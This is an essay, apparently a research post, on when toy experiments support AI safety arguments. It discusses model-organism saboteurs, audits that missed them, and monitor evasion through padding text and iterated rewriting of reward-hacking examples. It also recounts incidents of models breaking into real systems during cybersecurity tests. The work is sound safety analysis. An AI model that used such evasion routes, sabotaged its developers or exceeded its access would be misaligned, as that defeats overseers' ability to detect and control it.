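Consider again the network that must store two features in a single number, using either opposite directions or a shared one. Suppose the researchers conclude that opposite directions are better. They made four choices about the data:

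- Each feature occurs in 5% of inputs. The alternative is 20%.
- The features occur independently. The alternative is a correlation of 0.25 between their occurrences.
- A feature that occurs takes a random value between 0 and 1. The alternative is a value of exactly 1.
- The data includes inputs with neither feature. The alternative leaves those inputs out.

Four choices with two options each give $2^4=16$ runs. The table shows the expected squared error of opposite directions divided by that of the shared direction, so a ratio above 1 reverses the conclusion. Leaving out empty inputs increases both errors by the same factor, so each ratio applies to two runs.

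| Frequency | Correlation | Random values | Value always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.33 |

Changing the first three choices together reverses the conclusion, but changing any one or two choices does not. The default figure is 0.05, and changing a single choice raises it to 0.37 at most. Even adding up the three separate increases gives only about 0.60, so testing the choices one at a time makes the conclusion look safe.

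A short calculation explains the table. Let $p$ be the frequency of each feature and $k$ the chance that the second is present when the first is. If the value is always 1, the errors are $2pk$ for opposite directions and $p(1-k)$ for the shared direction, so the conclusion reverses when $k>1/3$. With random values, the errors are $pk/3$ and $p(1/3-k/4)$, and the boundary moves to $k=4/7$. A higher frequency and a higher correlation both increase $k$:

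$$k=p+\rho(1-p),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. Either change alone leaves $k$ below 0.29, but together they raise it to 0.40.

Only two of the 16 runs show a reversal, but they may be the most relevant. In a bag of words, every entry is 0 or 1, many words are common, and topics make words occur together.

### What agreement between variants can show

Philosophers of science have long debated how much support a conclusion gains from surviving every variant. The ecologist Richard Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." He recommended studying a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify everything else differently. If the models agree, the result probably doesn't come from the simplifications.

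Levins also gave an example of a fragile result. In a standard model of population growth, a higher growth rate $r$ leads to a smaller average population, but adding predation at a rate $c$ can reverse this:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=rx\left(1-\frac{x}{K}\right)-cx .$$

With a constant environment and $r>c$, the population settles at $K(1-c/r)$, which rises with $r$.

*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2005) develops the idea using the Volterra principle, which is that a pesticide killing both predators and prey increases the proportion of prey. In the simplest model, the average number of predators per prey animal is $rb/m$, where $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $m$ is the death rate of the predators, and $b$ measures how well predators turn prey into offspring. The pesticide lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so the ratio falls. The principle also holds in models that limit the prey population or the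 predators' appetite. Weisberg argues that when a varied enough set of models agree, real systems are likely to share the structure behind the result, but he doesn't regard robustness analysis as confirmation in itself.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models guarantees a true result only if at least one of the models is known to be true. If all the models are false, they may agree because they share a false assumption, and their agreement does not test that assumption. Levins replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993) by separating the common core $C$ of the models from the parts $V_1, V_2, \ldots$ that vary. If $C$ gives the result $R$ with each $V_i$, and the $V_i$ cover all admissible alternatives, then $C$ alone implies $R$. Modelers still need evidence to choose the core and the alternatives, and to test the predictions.

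If several scales from different manufacturers show the same weight, it is probably right. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that agreement among models isn't comparable, because a person's weight causes the scales' readings, whereas the truth of a conclusion doesn't cause models to reach it. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, defends a narrower benefit. Showing that a result doesn't need an assumption that might have produced it should raise confidence in the link between the core and the result. Varying an assumption that everyone already expected to be irrelevant adds almost nothing to that confidence.

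The original compressed computation experiments fit Orzack and Sober's objection, because their results agreed across levels of sparsity but all the networks were trained on labels that contained the leak. The later networks trained with higher-power losses are a better case for Levins, because they still shared neurons when the researchers changed the exponent or restored the random embedding.

In the 16-run example, the default run and the four runs that change one choice all agree. All five keep at least three of the four choices at their defaults, but no single option is common to all of them. A critic who looked for a shared assumption would therefore find none, and a defender could say that every default had proved dispensable, so Levins's alternatives have to include combinations of changes.

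Even a full grid supports conclusions about the target setting only if the real system has the core properties. Researchers can observe their toy networks directly, but they need separate evidence that the real system has them.

### Endless variants, high costs and convenient choices

No grid can include every possible distribution, but a conclusion often depends on only a few quantities of the distribution. For features whose value is always 1, the conclusion above depends only on $k$, however complicated the process that makes the features occur together.

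Researchers can also limit the grid to variants that someone is prepared to defend, since bad variants can make a sound result look weak. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) did this for three well-known multiverse analyses in social science by first stating which causal assumptions justified each specification. One result still looked fragile, another had been unstable because of specifications that no stated assumption justified, and the third, previously judged fragile, now looked robust.

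Each two-way choice added to the grid doubles the number of runs, so ten choices need 1,024. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU to train each autoencoder. At that rate, a grid of 16 combinations with three seeds each would take 576 hours, or 24 days on one GPU, which a well-funded laboratory can easily afford. To test larger models, researchers can run the full grid on small models and repeat only the worst combinations on the large ones, though small models may depend on the data differently.

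A well-chosen half of the grid can also be enough. In the example, the eight runs with an even number of changed choices include one of the two reversals. AI agents may reduce the labour too. *When AI Analysts Disagree* uses them for multiverse analysis, with 1,755 estimates across ten grids.

The most serious objection is that analysts can choose the variants that suit them, such as many harmless ones to defend a result or extreme ones to undermine it. Steegen et al. admit that the list of options is subjective, but argue that reporting a single option is more misleading. Writing down the plan in advance prevents researchers from choosing variants after seeing the results, but a plan with only one dataset still leaves the others untested. Inviting a sceptic to add options before the runs begin would help more.

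The share of runs that support a conclusion isn't the probability that it is true. Adding frequencies of 1% and 2% to the example would produce 32 runs, still with two reversals. The share of reversals would halve, even though the target setting hadn't changed.

### Taking the range from the target setting

Measurements from the target setting can replace some of this judgement. For word features, researchers can count how often pairs of words occur together and compare $k$ with the boundary of 1/3. Suppose that 28% of a random sample of 400 passages containing one word also contain the other. The 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 32%. Its upper end is just below the boundary, so a slightly different collection of text could reverse the conclusion.

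Measuring properties together is better than measuring them one at a time. If the frequent words in a collection are only weakly correlated and the strongly correlated words are rare, a frequency of 20% and a correlation of 0.25 may each be realistic even though no pair of words has both. Calculating $k$ for each pair avoids this problem.

Some statistics about the data can only be measured with the method being tested. Korznikov and colleagues let the frequencies of their artificial features vary by a factor of about 20,000 to match the long-tailed activations found in practice. But researchers observe such frequencies in autoencoders already trained on real models, and the experiment suggests that those autoencoders miss most rare features, so the true range could be wider.

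Lie detection has a similar problem. The AUROC of the invented probe depends on how often compliance and truth go together, and measuring that requires reliable labels for real conversations. Checking a random sample by hand gives a starting range, but only for current users and models. For a model that doesn't exist yet, researchers can measure several existing models and use a range wider than the spread among them, though how much wider is a matter of judgement.

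## What a safety argument needs from a toy result

A safety argument cites a toy result because of what it implies about the target setting. Written out as numbered premises, the inference is:

1. The method gave result $R$ on data $P$.
2. $R$ does not depend on any property of $P$ that the target's data lacks.
3. The people making the argument know the target's data well enough to judge premise 2.
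4. Therefore $R$ holds in the target.

Absences also count as properties here. If every conversation in $P$ is short, then $P$ has the property of containing no long ones, and premise 2 is false if long conversations break $R$. If absences didn't count, the target could contain something new that breaks $R$ even though all the premises are true.

Premises 1 and 2 already imply the conclusion. Without premise 3, premise 2 could still be true, but nobody would have good reason to assert it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) similarly distinguishes an argument's logical validity from its soundness, which also requires true premises. It calls specific doubts about a safety case defeaters, and a hidden assumption is a defeater for premise 2.

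The argument covers only differences in data. If the target model is also more capable than the one in the experiment, the argument needs a further premise about the model.

### Evidence for each premise

Premise 1 requires a measurable result, such as "the probe catches at least 80% of lies". Researchers can support it by repeating the experiment with new random seeds, checking a sample of the labels and releasing the code. This premise can fail too. For example, one lie probe's catch rate fell sharply when Cooney and colleagues corrected the code that set its threshold.

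Sensitivity analyses provide the evidence for premise 2. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) offers a good example from outside alignment. The benchmark simulates real laboratories so that AI agents can plan experiments in them. When an agent requests an experiment far from anything in a laboratory's records, the simulation has to extrapolate. The researchers replaced their method of extrapolation with an equally plausible one and reran the agents on six tasks. This changed 12% to 44% of the calculated results, but most of the conclusions stayed the same.

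If the replacement had changed almost none of the calculated results, unchanged conclusions would have been no evidence of robustness, so the first figure matters as much as the second. But "most" also means that some conclusions may have changed, and anyone whose safety argument relies on one conclusion needs to know whether that one did.

For premise 3, researchers can measure some properties of the target's data, such as conversation length, but have to estimate others. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) defines ecological validity as whether findings carry over to real-world settings, and describes it as a judgement rather than a computed statistic.

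A safety factor can allow for a poor match. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends small factors for well-validated simulations of constrained environments and larger ones for complex real-world settings. For example, if a monitor misses 4% of attacks in a simulation, a factor of 5 means planning for 20%. This works if the result is somewhat worse in the target, but not if it reverses, because a probe that ranks lies below honest answers in the target could miss nearly all the lies.

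Doubts about the premises add up. If there is a 5% chance that premise 1 is false and a 20% chance that premise 2 is false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 25%. If either is false, $R$ might still hold in the target for another reason, but the toy experiment would no longer be evidence for it.

### One setting or all of them

How much support premise 2 needs depends on what the safety argument claims. Let $T$ be the set of settings that matter in the target. A warning says that a failure $F$ can happen, while a reassurance says that a safeguard $G$ will work:

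$$\exists s\in T:\ F(s)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall s\in T:\ G(s).$$

One example is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but it can succeed any number of times and still be unreliable. Suppose researchers draw 60 settings at random from $T$ and the safeguard works in all of them. It could still fail in 5% of settings, since a safeguard with that failure rate would pass all 60 tests about one time in 22 ($0.95^{60}\approx 0.046$). This evidence may be good enough for ordinary mistakes, where a low average rate limits the harm, but not if a model could recognise the remaining 5% of settings and wait for them. The calculation also assumes that the settings are drawn at random, which researchers rarely do.

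An experiment can be strong evidence for a warning but weak evidence for a reassurance. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's audits would notice a model that sabotages the company. The researchers first told a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic and recorded its responses to real internal requests. They then removed the instructions and the model's private reasoning, and trained three saboteurs on what was left. They did not train the saboteurs to hide their behaviour from audits. Two benign models served as a comparison.

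An automated agent tested all five models, generating about 2,100 transcripts. A human researcher then had two hours to study the results and classified every model correctly. The agent's reports and average scores alone revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent nearly always rated individual transcripts correctly, but the incriminating transcripts got lost when it summarised thousands of them.

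This is good evidence that an automated audit can miss a saboteur that makes no special effort to hide, but much weaker evidence that an audit with a human will catch saboteurs. If these three were a random sample of saboteurs, an audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time. They weren't a random sample, though. Treutlein and colleagues point out that all three sometimes committed obvious sabotage, including in coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch. Some of the methods that got the models to admit their goal may work only on models trained in this way.

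The title claims only that an audit "can catch" an overt saboteur, and the experiment proves that. The summary goes further and suggests that the audit would catch overt sabotage by current Claude models.

### When the setting is implausible

One could object that an implausible setting makes even a warning worthless. If researchers train a model to misbehave and it does, they have learned little about ordinary models. Sheshadri and colleagues partly accept this objection for their own search for failures. They write that a failure's importance depends on whether a similar set-up could plausibly arise in deployment and whether the model would behave the same way outside an audit. They also advise caution about their frequency estimates, because they were deliberately looking for failures.

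The saboteur experiment shows how the objection can apply. The automated agent missed two saboteurs partly because their average scores were no worse than those of the benign models. But the benign models were more erratic than the Claude models Anthropic releases. Treutlein and colleagues say all three saboteurs would have been trivial to spot if the benign models had been as well behaved as the released ones. A defender of automated audits could therefore say that the agent failed because the comparison was unrealistic.

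One problem with that defence is that the benign models would also have stood out from released models, so a high score may reflect the side effects of fine-tuning more than sabotage. A model that became a saboteur through ordinary training might not have those side effects.

I think the objection is right about warnings about deployment, since $T$ contains only settings that matter there. It has less force against a claim about ability, such as "this model can write a hidden flaw into code", which needs only a setting in which the model does it. It also has less force when someone claims that an audit catches every saboteur, because a single missed saboteur refutes that claim, no matter how the researchers made the saboteur.

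*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares model organisms to the mice with induced diseases that medical researchers use to test treatments before trying them on people. The analogy supports using model organisms, but it also supports treating failures and successes differently. Researchers may drop a treatment that fails in mice, but they still have to test a successful one in people. The document says that model organisms can "verify" whether safety methods are effective, which is a stronger claim than a mouse study could support about a drug.

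### Anthropic's case for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assesses whether Claude Mythos Preview might take harmful actions of its own accord. It concludes that the overall risk is very low, though higher than for previous models. It argues mainly that the model is unlikely to attempt serious harm, and that monitoring and security measures would probably stop it if it did. Results from model organisms support both claims.

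In February, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 described three exercises in which auditors looked for deliberately misaligned models. It concluded that the audits caught "at least the large majority of concerning behaviors studied", at least in the weaker models used for the exercises. The April document adds a fourth exercise, which the audit failed. The model in that exercise put flaws into code only after working across several sessions with the same external memory file.

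Anthropic replies that the failure fits its existing view that audits may miss behaviour that is rare or absent in the audit's scenarios and in the company's own use of the model. It adds that its current internal use would not trigger this behaviour and that its monitoring detected it. This reply is reasonable, but it adds the data assumption that internal use won't change. Anthropic acknowledges that a new tool could change it.

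The table lists five data assumptions behind the case, and what remains open in the passages that discuss them.

| Data assumption | What Anthropic states | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Model organisms resemble models that become misaligned by accident | Some were much weaker than Mythos Preview, and researchers worked hard to hide the bad trait in only one major exercise | How far detection depends on the way researchers made the training data |
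| Audit scenarios resemble real use | Audits may miss rare behaviour | How rare a behaviour has to be before audits miss it |
| Tests of secret-keeping are realistic | The secret is in the prompt, which may make it harder to keep | How well the model would keep a secret it had learned in training |
| Training did not reward the appearance of the model's written reasoning | By mistake, reward code could see the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes | Whether this affected the final model |
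| Test attacks resemble those the model would make | Detection rates for each source of attacks | How often each kind would occur |

The secret-keeping assumption matters because an unrealistically hard test makes the model look worse at hiding things than it is, which favours the safety conclusion. Anthropic identifies this problem and describes training that would help measure it.

In the first row, the argument leaves out conditions that the study reported. Anthropic's summary of the saboteur experiment says that the researchers did not explicitly train the models to conceal their sabotage, and that a human and an automated agent together found all three. The summary leaves out that the agent alone revealed only one, and that some of the admissions may depend on how the researchers trained the models. Anthropic also writes that audits detected the misaligned models in all previous exercises,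 although a footnote gives a success rate of 7 out of 10 for one exercise.

Anthropic's reporting on monitoring is much better, because it separates scores by where the examples came from. The current version of one monitor flagged 100% of synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour, and 5 of 7 real internal transcripts that showed reckless behaviour or a security risk. It flagged almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy found by a tester from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Seven real transcripts are too few for a firm comparison, since the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is about 29% to 96%, but a pooled score would not have shown the differences between sources.

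The best attack strategy relied on a weakness in the monitoring. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to exploit such weaknesses competently unless its prompt contained details about them. The reassurance therefore depends on the model not knowing those details, and readers can see from the results how much. If 10% of attacks used that strategy and all of them evaded the monitor, and the monitor caught 95% of the rest, it would catch about 86% overall.

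Anthropic also varied some properties of the data. On a difficult set of attacks, the same monitor's detection rate fell from 87% to 63% when a long stretch of harmless text came before the attack, and to 32% with harmless text on both sides. The company considers the last case less realistic because it runs the monitor many times within a single transcript.

In another test, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite examples of reward hacking so that the monitor used during training would miss them. After one attempt, the monitor still flagged all of them often enough to count as a severe issue. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and had up to ten rounds, about 40% fell below that threshold. Readers can see that the result depends on feedback and repeated attempts. They can also judge Anthropic's argument that the second setup is unrealistic because Anthropic doesn't train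 models against this monitor.

### What the audits did not predict

METR (2026) reviewed the February report and agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the audit was. The model may have recognised some of the tests, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the audit had missed. METR also drew some of its confidence from the target setting itself, saying it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

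In September, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. One incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and took place in January, before the February report, but Anthropic found it only months later.

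Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It says the condition missing from its tests was a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. It calls building evaluations that represent real deployment an open research problem.

None of the four incidents involved Mythos Preview, so they don't refute the April conclusion about that model. But they weaken premise 3 for any argument that relies on similar audits, because the company had overlooked a setting that mattered. In its assessment of the later Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

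### What to report

Each premise calls for certain information:

- For premise 1, researchers need to report the exact result, and who or what produced the examples and labels.
- For premise 2, they need to report the range they tested for each data assumption, the value at which the verdict changes, and separate scores for subgroups.
- For premise 3, they need an estimate of each property in the target setting and the source of that estimate.

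Researchers should also release the generator, meaning the prompts, scripts and settings that produced the data, so that others can test assumptions the original team never thought of. Anthropic released the transcript of its most serious incident for a similar reason. Output from a public generator could end up in the training data of later models. One precaution is to include a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find and exclude such data, as Anthropic does with public test sets.

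Suppose a bank wants to use a probe to catch lies by the assistant that answers its customers' questions. Researchers test the probe on 1,000 lies and 1,000 honest answers, all written by the bank's own model. Of the lies, 900 followed an instruction to lie and 100 were unprompted. The researchers claim that the probe catches at least 80% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. It catches 878 of the 1,000 lies, so the claim seems secure.

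| Data assumption | In the experiment | Range tested | Verdict changes | In the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of lies told on instruction | 90% | 0% to 100% | Below 55% | Probably near 0% |
| Length of conversation | Under 1,000 words | Up to 20,000 words | Above 8,000 words | 6% exceed 8,000 words (sample of 500) |
| Author of the answers | The bank's model | Two other models | No change found | The bank's model |
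| Language | English | English and Spanish | No change found | 97% English or Spanish |
| Share of wrong labels | 3% (second check of 200) | Not tested | Unknown | Does not apply |

The first row comes from the subgroup scores. The probe caught 810 of the 900 lies told on instruction (90%) and 68 of the 100 unprompted ones (68%). If a share $w$ of lies is told on instruction, the overall rate is

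$$0.90\,w+0.68\,(1-w),$$

which reaches 80% at $w\approx 0.55$. With only 100 unprompted lies, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 58% to 76%, so the verdict could change anywhere between $w\approx 0.29$ and $w\approx 0.69$. This uncertainty makes no difference here. Nobody tells the bank's assistant to lie, so $w$ is probably near zero, and even the upper end of the interval is below 80%.

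Premise 2 is therefore false for the claimed result. If the 100 examples are typical, the bank can still argue that the probe catches about two thirds of unprompted lies in conversations of ordinary length. Whether that is enough depends on the bank's other safeguards.

The table also shows what the researchers don't know. They haven't tested how labelling errors affect the result, and 3% of conversations are in languages they didn't try. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that every study state the population, task, context and AI system for which its findings should hold, and what further evidence would extend them. For the bank, one sentence under the table could cover this: "These results apply to this model's answers in English and Spanish, and other languages would need their own labelled examples."

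The rows a table needs depend on the claim it supports. This table omits the share of answers that are lies because that share affects neither the catch rate nor the false-alarm rate. If the bank claimed that most flagged answers are lies, that share would be the most important row. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, the probe flags about ten honest answers for every lie it could catch, so at most one flag in eleven is correct.

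### Datasheets, checklists and preregistration

Several existing norms cover parts of this information. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) lists questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and labelling, and about the uses its creators advise against. A datasheet would record who wrote the bank's example lies. But it describes a dataset rather than a conclusion, so it has no natural place for the value at which a verdict changes.

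The REFORMS checklist (Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) has 32 questions for scientific studies that use machine learning. Researchers who complete it give evidence that their findings apply beyond the study and state the contexts in which they don't expect the findings to hold, which is close to premise 2.

The checklist guidance for papers at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, asks authors to point out strong assumptions and how robust their results are when those assumptions fail. It mentions independence and noiseless settings as examples. If researchers had followed this guidance thoroughly for every toy experiment, they would have stated many of the hidden assumptions. But authors can satisfy it with a sentence or two about limitations, and they can only discuss assumptions they have noticed.

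In preregistration, researchers publish their plan before they see the results. That plan could specify the claimed result and the rows of the table.

The evidence on whether such norms change practice is mixed. Pineau and colleagues reported that the share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from about half to about three quarters around the time the conference introduced a checklist in 2019. But the conference also introduced a policy encouraging authors to submit code, so the checklist may not have caused the increase.

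A randomised trial at the journal *PLOS ONE* gives clearer evidence from another field. Hair and colleagues (2019) assigned 1,689 manuscripts on animal research either to the usual process or to a request that authors complete a reporting checklist. The request had no effect on full compliance with the guidelines. Only one item clearly improved. With the request, 74% of manuscripts described how the animals were kept, compared with 52% without it.

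Preregistration seems to have a larger effect when someone enforces it. With registered reports, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before the results exist. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, which could explain some of the gap. Claesen and colleagues (2021) looked at 27 preregistered psychology studies without this enforcement and found that only 2 had followed their plans completely and only one had disclosed all its deviations.

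These results support the objection that reporting rules become box-ticking. A table of numbers is somewhat harder to fill in carelessly than a list of yes-or-no questions, because anyone with the generator can check where the verdict changes. Researchers could still choose a range that favours their result or leave out a row that weakens it, unless a sceptic can add rows first.

The other common objection is that such rules slow down exploratory work. This is a serious drawback, because researchers trying out an idea in a toy setting often don't know yet what they will conclude, let alone which assumptions the conclusion depends on. If they had to test every assumption first, they would try fewer ideas, and most toy results never support a safety argument anyway.

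People who cite a result in a safety argument should therefore be responsible for providing the full table when they cite it, because they know which claim they need and have the best access to the target's data. The original researchers would only have to save the generator and record where each example and label came from.
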